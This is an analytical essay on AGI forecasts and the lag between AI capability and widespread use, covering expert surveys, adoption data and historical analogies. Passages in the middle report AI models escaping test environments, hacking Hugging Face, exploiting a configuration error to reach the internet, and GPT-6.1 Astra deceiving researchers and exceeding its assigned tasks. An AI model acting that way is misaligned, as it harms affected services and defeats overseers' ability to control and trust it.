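Suppose a forecaster gives a 60% chance that the capability arrives in 2030 and a 40% chance that it arrives in 2040. Whichever year it arrives, there is a 60% chance of a one-year lag before the system reaches the stated level of use and a 40% chance of a ten-year lag. The table shows when the system would reach that level.

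| | Lag of 1 year (60%) | Lag of 10 years (40%) |
|---|---|---|
| **Capability in 2030 (60%)** | 2031 (36% chance) | 2040 (24% chance) |
| **Capability in 2040 (40%)** | 2041 (24% chance) | 2050 (16% chance) |

The median date for widespread use is 2040, nine years later than the sum of the medians for the two steps. The median date for the capability is 2030, and the median lag between capability and widespread use is one year. The chance of widespread use by 2031 is only 36%, because that requires both steps to go quickly. Averages can be added, so the average capability date of 2034 plus the average lag of 4.6 years gives the average date of use, 2038.6. This works only if both the capability and its widespread use are certain to happen eventually.

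The lag may also depend on when the capability arrives. If it arrives in 2030, firms might need ten years to prepare their records and change their rules. If it arrives in 2040, they might need only one, because they would have spent the 2030s preparing for weaker systems. Widespread use would begin in 2040 in the first case and 2041 in the second, so a forecaster who can't tell which case is right could still predict the start of widespread use to within a year.

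#### When AI speeds up its own adoption

More capable systems could shorten the lag by doing some of the work of adoption, such as converting old records, writing software to connect systems and training staff. Suppose a system first exists in 2030 and would normally take eight years to reach half of all firms. In 2033, with five years of work left, a better system appears that does the work of adoption five times faster. The remaining work takes one year, so AI reaches half of all firms in 2034 instead of 2038.

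That assumes the better system can speed up everything. If two of the five remaining years are spent waiting for regulators, only the other three shrink, to about seven months, and adoption reaches half of all firms in the second half of 2035. The share of the delay spent waiting for people matters here for the same reason it does in automated research.

A forecaster who adds a fixed lag to the date of the first capable system assumes that AI either stops improving or can't help with adoption. Forecasters who instead assume that a sufficiently capable system spreads at once leave out every delay that doesn't depend on how capable it is.

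#### Where the lag starts

The same lag between capability and use can't be added to every forecast, because some forecast dates already include part of it. Suppose a system usually takes eight years to spread after it first exists, and the first year passes before it goes on sale. Only seven years then remain after the Forecasting Research Institute's milestone, so adding eight would count the first year twice.

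For AI research, the lag after that milestone could even be negative, because a developer might use a system for its own research before selling it. Someone who wants to know when AI will begin to improve itself should start from the date the system exists, or from a milestone defined by research.

### Converting the panel's forecast

The median expert's forecast of 2050 is conditional on the panel agreeing before 2100 that AGI exists. To get the overall chance by a given year, we multiply the conditional chance by 80%, the probability that the panel will agree before 2100.

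| By | Chance if agreement comes before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

The overall chance is 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. If it rises in a straight line between those years, it reaches 50% in 2057 or 2058, which puts the overall median seven or eight years after the published one. For superforecasters, the same multiplication gives about a 40% chance by 2047, so their overall median is also later than the published year.

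A conditional median can also hide a large change of opinion. If experts became more sceptical and gave AGI only a 50% chance before 2100, but still thought it would probably come by 2050 if it came this century, the published date would stay at 2050 while the overall median moved to 2100.

#### Why the result is only approximate

The 80% and the 2050 are the median answers to two separate questions and may come from different people. The three hypothetical experts in this table show how much that can matter.

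| | Chance before 2100 | Chance by 2050 if before 2100 | Overall chance by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| Expert B | 80% | 20% | 16% |
| Expert C | 95% | 90% | 86% |
| **Median** | **80%** | **50%** | **25%** |

Multiplying the medians in the first two columns gives 40%, but the median expert's overall chance is 25%. With other numbers, multiplying the medians could give too low a figure. The reliable method is to multiply each expert's two answers first and then take the median, which requires the individual answers.

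The median expert's distribution also understates the panel's overall uncertainty, because it leaves out much of the disagreement between experts. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) analysed the panel's first questions and found that about half of the variation in forecasts came from disagreement between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty. If the same is true of the AGI question, and the quartiles of 2039 and 2065 describe a typical expert's uncertainty, combining all the experts' distributions would double the variance. The middle half of the combined distribution would then span about 37 years instead of 26 (26 × √2, assuming the shape stays similar).

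### What the panel will agree on

On the AGI question, experts were predicting the panel's verdict, which isn't quite the same as predicting AGI. The panel could fail to recognise AGI, declare it too early, or take years to decide.

titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, explains the difference using an earlier question about the speed of AI progress up to 2030. Suppose someone gives "rapid" progress a 23% chance. They think the panel would call it rapid with 90% probability if it were, and with 20% probability if it weren't. The chance of a "rapid" verdict is then 0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2, or about 36%, well above the 23% that they give to rapid progress itself.

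The earlier question also led to a reporting error. Panelists had to predict what share of the panel would choose "rapid", but the Institute first reported the average answer of 23% as the chance of rapid progress. A panelist who thought rapid progress was impossible would still answer 23% if they expected that share of the panel to choose "rapid". The Institute corrected its report after the criticism. The AGI question avoids this problem because experts gave the probability that more than half of the panel would agree.

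The possibility of a wrong verdict still affects the forecast. Suppose an expert gives AGI an 85% chance before 2100, and thinks the panel has a 92% chance of recognising AGI if it exists and a 10% chance of wrongly declaring it if it doesn't. The chance of a majority verdict is then about 80%. Doubt about the panel lowers the expert's high probability here, although it raised a low one in titotal's example.

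The need for panelists to agree may also add to the delay. If a company starts selling a qualifying system in 2050, panelists will need evidence that it outperforms professionals in every office occupation, and such tests take time. Some panelists may not believe the tests until they see firms relying on the system. The date of agreement would then depend partly on use, even though the definition requires only that the system be on sale. Panelists could also agree early, if impressive results persuade them before anyone has tested the system in less prominent occupations.

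Ezra Karger of the Forecasting Research Institute defended this kind of question to titotal, arguing that the Institute can score predictions about a verdict for accuracy, whereas people may never agree on whether progress was really rapid. He added that even a panelist who would call progress rapid whatever happened can usefully predict what the other panelists will say. titotal accepted that scoring is valuable, but replied that one answer can't separate what people believe about AI from what they believe about the panel. The proposed solution is to ask about both. This would work for AGI too, although nobody could soon score the longest forecasts, which run to 2099, when few of today's panelists will be around to vote.

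### What real forecasts date

Shane Legg of Google DeepMind distinguishes between "minimal" and "full" AGI. Minimal AGI can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do. Full AGI can do everything human minds can do, including exceptional work such as developing new scientific theories and composing symphonies. In December 2025, The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* reported that Legg expected full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI.

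Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, uses a definition close to Legg's full AGI. It requires physical skills and all human cognitive abilities, including the ability to come up with something like general relativity or a new genre of art. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026) reports his latest dates.

| Forecast | Date | Event |
|---|---|---|
| Surveyed AI researchers, December 2024 | 50% by 2042 | Machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people are feasible |
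| Legg, December 2025 | 50% by 2028 | An agent can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do |
| Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, April–May 2026 | Conditional median 2050; overall median in the late 2050s | Most panelists agree that a system meeting the Institute's standard is on sale |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | Median August 2028 | One system passes the four easier tests |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | Median October 2032 | One system passes the four harder tests, including building the model car |
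| Hassabis, October 2026 | 2028 or 2029 | A system has all human cognitive abilities |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | 35–65% before 2028 | AI matches or beats top experts in almost all cognitive work, if nobody deliberately slows development |

None of these forecasts predicts widespread use. The panel's date is the latest in the table, and even it requires only a product to be for sale. To estimate when AI will be doing most office work, readers have to add a lag for adoption to each date.

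Other people use "timelines" for events that may not depend on widespread use. Zvi Mowshowitz lists several, including the time until AI affects the physical world and the time until people's decisions can no longer change how things turn out. The second could come while most firms still use little AI, if a few systems inside one company were powerful enough. Adding the time businesses take to adopt software would then make the forecast far too late.

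### Disagreement about words and about the world

We can test whether a disagreement over AGI dates is about definitions by replacing "AGI" with a description of the event and seeing whether the dates still differ. Elon Musk and Yann LeCun's argument over whether superintelligence had arrived might largely disappear under this test. El Cronista reports no dispute between them about whether Claude had helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis or whether level 5 self-driving cars existed.

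Legg and the panel disagree mostly about how soon AI will advance, and less about what counts as AGI. Legg's date for minimal AGI is about 30 years earlier than the panel's overall median, partly because his standard is lower. But full AGI would presumably meet the panel's standard of performance, and Legg estimates it would come between 2031 and 2034 if minimal AGI came in 2028. Allowing another two years for the system to go on sale and become cheap enough gives 2036 at the latest, which is still more than 20 years before the panel's median. This calculation is rough because the dates and lags are all uncertain, but no reasonable correction would remove a gap that large.

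People also disagree about when clearly defined events will happen. In the same survey, the panel forecast when an AI model would first succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours, as measured by METR. The median was 2030 for experts, 2028 for superforecasters and 2037 for the public. The question didn't depend on a definition of AGI, so differing definitions can't explain the differences between these forecasts.

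Some evidence already suggests that the experts were too cautious. The best 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey began on 20 April 2026, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Claude Mythos. If horizons kept doubling every four months, they would reach eight hours in under six months, years before the experts' median forecast for that milestone. This is a reason to suspect that the panel's AGI date is also too late, but not a strong one, because a system that can do a day's programming may still be far from outperforming professionals in every office occupation.

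Hassabis and Gary Marcus agree on a definition of AGI but disagree about when it will arrive. In January 2026, Hassabis said that AGI was five to ten years away. In *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis*, Marcus (2026) takes this to mean 2031 to 2036. A few months later, Hassabis said 2030, give or take a year. Marcus agrees with the caution Hassabis showed in January, but rejects the 2030 estimate and predicts that there will be no AGI this decade.

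By October, Hassabis was saying 2028 or 2029, so the middle of his range had moved about five years earlier in nine months. If he still meant the same thing by AGI, he had come to expect faster progress. Tom's Guide attributes part of the change to progress with AI agents. It also reports that he chose some of his urgent language to make governments, economists and the public take AI more seriously. The dates may still be sincere, but that motive makes them harder to interpret than answers to an anonymous survey.

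Costa argues that a dated forecast needs a stated target, a measure of progress towards it, and a rule for deciding when the measure has reached it. Hassabis has stated a target, but nobody has a scale that shows how close AI is to inventing a new genre of art. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much of his five-year change progress in 2026 justified. The panel's question about eight-hour tasks meets all three requirements, although it covers a much narrower ability.

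Better definitions would remove only some of these disagreements. Sarma and colleagues note that people with similar training, working in the same organisation with the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timelines. They may disagree about whether current methods will keep working, how much AI will speed up research, or how quickly firms will adopt it. Someone who expects AGI in 2030 and 15 years of slow adoption can give the same date for widespread use, 2045, as someone who expects AGI in 2043 and adoption within two years.

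## How long the gap between capability and use has been

Whether adoption takes two years or 15 depends partly on which events mark its start and end. A developer may use a new system for its own work within days and release it within months, while customers may take decades to reorganise around it. The causes of delay also differ by stage. Security problems can keep a developer from using the system in its own research, bad behaviour by the system can prevent its release, and old habits, laws and buildings can limit how much firms benefit from it after release.

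### Use inside the developer

A developer can use a new system almost immediately because the system already runs on the developer's computers. For instance, OpenAI's proposed Navier–Stokes proof came from an internal model that no customer could use.

In 2026, though, security problems sometimes kept OpenAI from using its own models. In July, its models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and four other services. In an August statement, OpenAI said it had immediately stopped running its most capable models in research clusters wherever they could execute code. It added that stricter security had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

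Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) aimed at deployment and also put its largest planned run on hold. OpenAI restarted that run on 28 August. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that smaller training runs and evaluations continued during the pause.

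In September, a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and using them internally. It resumed both on 1 October, after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

A pause in training delays the next system, not the use of an existing one, so it changes when the capability arrives but not the deployment lag. A pause in internal use does lengthen the lag, but 11 days hardly matters in a forecast that spans decades.

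Such pauses would matter more if they became longer or more frequent, which could happen as models get better at breaking out. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that OpenAI had AI agents look for weaknesses in its training environments, and that the agents found some in almost every service that still had an outside connection. OpenAI now trains its most capable models without internet access. Even so, NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* reports that METR and another safety organisation, Redwood Research, said in October that they had found several new vulnerabilities.

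### Release to the public

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but cancelled the launch. The company had expected a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially at tasks done without human help, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied* (Gangwar, 2026). But in internal tests the model reportedly tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks. *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (Moon, 2026) likewise attributes the decision to the model not meeting safety standards. OpenAI described the problem more mildly, saying the model wasn't good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what it had done (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*, 2026).

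None of the six definitions of AGI explicitly requires a system to do only what people have authorised. A system could therefore meet a capability definition and still be unfit for release.

The delay was short. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, between two and a half and seven weeks after customers would have had its predecessor, GPT-6.1, in October. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports that paying ChatGPT subscribers and software developers can use it. It is OpenAI's first public model rated "high" for self-improvement, the ability to speed up the development of new AI. OpenAI rated its cybersecurity risk "critical" and released it with more monitoring and stricter filters.

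A developer can also release a model while withholding some of its abilities. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September, it gave only a small group of testers access to the model's full hacking abilities. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests.

Such restrictions could delay AGI under the Forecasting Research Institute's definition, which requires a system on sale to do at least 90% of the tasks in every office occupation. One such occupation is testing clients' computer systems by trying to break into them. If the public version of a model refuses most of that work, it can't meet the definition, even if the unrestricted version does the job better than any professional. A developer that never lifted the restriction could postpone AGI under this definition until someone else sold a system that met it.

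OpenAI also had commercial reasons to release a new model quickly. Bloomberg notes that GPT-6.2 Astra came out days before Anthropic's stock market debut, while OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. A developer could wait longer if it had no close rival, or if it expected to gain more from using a model in its own research than from selling it.

### Use after release

People can start using a model soon after it goes on sale, but firms have been slower. ChatGPT has about 1.2 billion weekly users, but only 18% of American firms told the US Census Bureau in November 2025 that they used AI, rising to 22% in July 2026. At that rate of half a percentage point a month, the share would reach 50% in early 2031. It will probably get there sooner, because adoption often speeds up before it levels off. The survey also counts firms rather than workers, so a plumbing firm with two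 employees can count as much as a bank.

Counting users can also exaggerate how much work AI does. *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) discusses an August 2024 survey in which 40% of US adults used generative AI, but using it took up only 0.5–3.5% of work hours. The survey also reported that generative AI had spread faster than personal computers, which only 20% of adults had adopted three years after they went on sale. The paper objects that a computer cost far more than access to a chatbot, and that the comparison ignores how many hours people spent using each.

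People may not use the best model they already have. O'Reilly, a technology publisher, reports that about a year after OpenAI introduced models that reason before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's free users and 7% of its paying users used them on a given day. Narayanan and Kapoor's *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) says that use rose dramatically once GPT-5 began choosing automatically when to reason. Much of this delay came from a menu that people had to understand, and a change to the product removed it.

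Large firms are further along in adopting AI than the Census figures suggest. *The state of AI in 2026* (McKinsey, 2026) found that 40% of firms with more than $1 billion in revenue were scaling up their use of AI agents, compared with 27% a year earlier. But the share of respondents who reported any effect of AI on earnings stayed at 37%.

Output can lag behind use even in software, where AI is unusually capable. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026) reports on a study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, which found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads didn't rise to match.

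One possible reason is that coding is only part of the work. Suppose the 180% means that programmers coded 2.8 times as fast, while design, testing and everything else took as long as before. Releases would then rise by 30% if coding had previously taken about 36% of the time. Downloads also depend on demand, and a user with enough apps may ignore a new one however quickly it was written.

### Electricity and robotaxis

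In 1990, the economic historian Paul David asked whether long delays are normal for technologies that spread through a whole economy, using the electric dynamo as his main example. Industry needed decades of reorganisation before electricity delivered its full economic value, as Buteau explains in *New technologies take time to reach the productivity stats*.

Narayanan and Kapoor cite David's finding that electricity had little visible effect on productivity figures for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station in 1882. Factory owners gained little from electrification at first. The large gains came after they rearranged whole factories around production lines, gave workers more autonomy and changed how they hired and trained them.

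However, the 40 years include a long period when few factories could buy electricity at all. The delay was closer to two decades if counted from about 1900, when electric motors were spreading through industry. Neither starting point is wrong, but the longer figure may overstate the delay for AI, because most offices already have computers and internet connections.

Researchers disagree about whether such delays are getting shorter. An article published by the IMF (2025) argues that productivity gains from information technology came with unprecedented speed compared with the early gains from steam, and that societies have become better at using new technologies. *Artificial Intelligence and the Modern Productivity Paradox*, by Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson, suggests that AI's delay may be longer because, as irvingwb (2025) summarises the argument, AI needs more accompanying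 inventions, investments and regulations than earlier technologies did. There have been too few comparable technologies to settle the question from history alone.

Robotaxis are a more recent example. In 2005, five driverless vehicles finished a 132-mile desert course in a race organised by the US defence research agency DARPA. Google began its self-driving project in 2009. The project became Waymo, which launched a paid taxi service in Phoenix in December 2018, at first mostly with safety drivers, and opened driverless rides to the general public there in October 2020. Paid rides therefore began 13 years after the desert race, and driverless rides for the public began 15 years after it.

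Engineers spent most of those years developing the capability, not deploying it, because the cars of 2005 couldn't drive safely in a city. If "can drive" only means finishing a course once, with no pedestrians, the capability existed in 2005 and the years after that were deployment lag. A definition of AGI that doesn't specify an error rate is ambiguous in the same way. People can count the years needed to make a system reliable as part of the timeline to AGI or as part of the lag after it, and some may count them twice.

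### The argument that diffusion sets the pace

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude from such cases that AI will transform the economy over decades. "Diffusion" is their word for the social process by which use of a technology spreads. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. AI changes the economy when people use it, and not when a laboratory develops it.
2. Between a new AI method and its economic effects, companies have to build products, people have to learn to use them, and organisations and laws have to adapt.
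3. Each of these steps has a speed limit, which better AI doesn't remove because its causes lie outside the AI system.
4. With earlier general-purpose technologies, such as electricity and computers, the process took decades.
5. AI's economic effects will therefore probably take decades too, even if its capabilities improve quickly.

Narayanan's slides in *AI as Normal Technology* illustrate the stages with AI that writes software. The table adds some of the limits from the essay.

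| Stage | Example | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|
| Methods | Large language models | Shortages of computing power; researchers crowding around popular ideas |
| Products | An AI code editor | Safety testing; knowledge that firms have never written down |
| Early adoption | Individuals making simple apps with AI | Habits, and the time needed to learn |
| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | The structure of organisations; laws and social norms |

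AI can have effects before anyone deploys it. The models that hacked Hugging Face did so during a test, and a model that does research inside its developer can improve the next model without being sold. The hacking mainly challenges Narayanan and Kapoor's views on safety, which they defend separately. Faster research inside a company is compatible with their economic argument, because firms would still have to adopt the resulting models. They write that the argument would hold even if methods could improve arbitrarily fast.

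The claim that better AI doesn't remove the limits is the hardest to defend. In an earlier study, the pair listed about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about people by predicting outcomes such as crime or child maltreatment. Most still relied on simple, decades-old statistical methods, largely because complex models are harder to test for safety. For example, the health software company Epic sold a tool for detecting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, that did well in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it had partly relied on the doctor's diagnosis.

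A careful data scientist could have caught this mistake, and a system that could do any task would have that skill, so the mistake wasn't an external obstacle in the way a law is. Air traffic control, an example in the 2025 guide, illustrates external obstacles better. It still runs on mid-20th-century technology, although the consequences of failing to modernise have become obvious. More capable software wouldn't necessarily help, because the obstacles are institutional.

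In May 2026, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Narayanan and Kapoor again listed products, workflows and regulation as limits on how fast AI affects the labour market. They note that many people accept this part of their view but not the part about safety.

Critics doubt that past gaps between capability and use are a good guide to AI. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens accepts that AI's effects may be gradual at first, but calls it a non sequitur to conclude that AI is continuous with earlier technologies. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites an interview in which Narayanan apparently described a future where chief executives could leave most big decisions to AI. The post argues that such a system would have to think much as people do, and so would hardly be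 a normal technology.

The disagreement is partly about how advanced the AI is. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a world with much better AI than today's, but say they don't know what would come after it. They concede in a footnote to the guide that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. Their argument is therefore a weaker forecast for systems that could do every task than for the next few generations of products.

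### If AI could do the work of adoption

One reply is that adoption is made up of tasks, so AI that can do any task can do those too.

Some people expect AGI to remove every barrier to adoption. In 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor thought AI companies were reluctantly starting to accept that they might have to build products and encourage adoption rather than rely on AGI. In *AI as Social Technology*, Farrell and Shalizi (2026) mock writers who treat AGI as an alkahest, the alchemists' imagined universal solvent, that would dissolve human institutions and leave only progress.

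A modest version of the reply is more convincing. Electric motors required new factory layouts because they worked differently from the steam engines they replaced. A system that could do everything a remote employee does would require much less rearrangement, since it could read the same emails, attend the same video meetings and edit the same documents. It would lack the firm's unwritten knowledge at first, but new employees do too, and most learn enough within months. This argument holds only if the system can learn on the job, which some definitions of AGI require and others don't.

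#### Law

AI can write a licence application but can't grant the licence. Legislators and regulators could use AI to work faster if they chose to, but air traffic control shows how long public bodies can put up with outdated methods. Regulators can also revoke licences, which Narayanan and Kapoor think was a big part of why the robotaxi company Cruise fell behind Waymo.

But much office work needs no licence, and nobody has to approve an AI system before it writes advertisements or plans a delivery route. Laws would therefore delay adoption more in some occupations and countries than in others, and firms could start where the rules were loosest.

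#### Liability

Firms also need to know who will pay for mistakes. Suppose an insurer will cover an AI bookkeeper only if evidence shows that its rate of serious errors is below one in 10,000. That takes about 30,000 entries with no serious error, by the usual rule of thumb. A firm that makes 100 entries a day would need 300 days, but 100 similar firms that pooled their records would need three days.

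Pooling helps much less when errors come to light slowly. If the tax authority audits returns three years after a firm files them, a complete record of the AI's tax work takes at least three years, however many returns it prepares. A developer could avoid the wait by agreeing to pay for any mistakes itself. It would then bear a risk that the insurer had refused, so it would have to be rich or very confident in the AI.

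#### Trust

Better capabilities could lengthen the gap between capability and use, because more capable AI isn't always easier to trust. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, which was supposed to be much better at working without help, because it didn't reliably stay within its authority. As systems become able to do more damage, customers might reasonably demand stronger evidence that they can be trusted before giving them access to a bank account.

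Narayanan and Kapoor expect markets to reward caution, since AI that nobody can control makes too many mistakes to be worth buying. They expect a growing share of human work to consist of controlling AI and specifying what it should do. But they admit that if a person has to approve every action, the person tends to start approving without checking, or else the firm loses business to less careful rivals. Pistillo and colleagues likewise expect competition to push companies into handing over more decisions. Which pressure is stronger probably depends on how soon mistakes become visible. A shop notices quickly if its AI orders 10,000 umbrellas instead of 100, but a bank might take years to discover that its AI has been making bad loans.

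#### Physical investment

A system that meets METR's definition could design a warehouse but might not be able to build one, because the definition covers only non-physical work. HLMI covers construction too, but people or machines would still have to make the robots to do it.

Suppose factories made enough robots in their first year to do the work of one million people, doubled production every year, and no robots wore out. The robots would not be able to do the work of 100 million people until the seventh year. Even this growth, which would be extraordinarily fast for heavy machinery, would leave a lag of several years. Office work doesn't require robots, but it does require enough chips to run the AI.

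The reply is therefore strongest for unregulated office work where mistakes show up quickly. AI that could do every task might spread through such work within months, if its developer sold it and had enough chips. In surgery or house rewiring, its help with adoption would remove only part of the delay.

### Why today's adoption is weak evidence

Much of the data on AI adoption is about systems that can do only part of a job. A firm that buys one has to decide which parts to give it, who will check the results, and how people will take over when it fails. This extra work might be most of the reason firms hesitate, and they would avoid much of it with a system that could do the whole job.

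Suppose an insurance clerk spends an hour on each claim, and AI can do 40 minutes of that work instantly. If the clerk then spends 25 minutes explaining the claim to the AI and checking its work, the firm saves only 15 minutes per claim. A manager could reasonably decide that this doesn't justify retraining 200 people. If the AI could reliably handle the entire claim, the firm would save the whole hour, and the manager might decide differently. The study by Demirer and colleagues likewise measures what happens when AI speeds up coding while people still do much of the rest, so it can't show what would happen if AI did everything from design to release.

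Today's figures could also be too optimistic, because the first uses of AI tend to be ones where mistakes do little harm. Narayanan and Kapoor report that most American doctors use AI, but that this includes transcribing dictated notes. The share who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024. If the easiest uses come first, later ones may take longer than the early growth suggests.

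Data on the obstacles that would remain are more useful. The time regulators take to approve a medical device, or insurers take to cover a new risk, should help us estimate how soon AI that can do any task would be used, because such AI would face many of the same procedures. The speed at which firms outsource office work might help too, since outsourcing also means giving whole jobs to capable people outside the firm.

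AI developers may be the best current example of fast adoption. They understand the technology, need few permits to use it on their own code, and already own or rent the chips. By Anthropic's own measurements, Claude came to lead a quarter of the company's AI research within six months, while the share of US firms that use AI at all rose by four percentage points in eight months. The two figures measure different things. A hospital or a small building firm would probably take much longer to adopt the same system.
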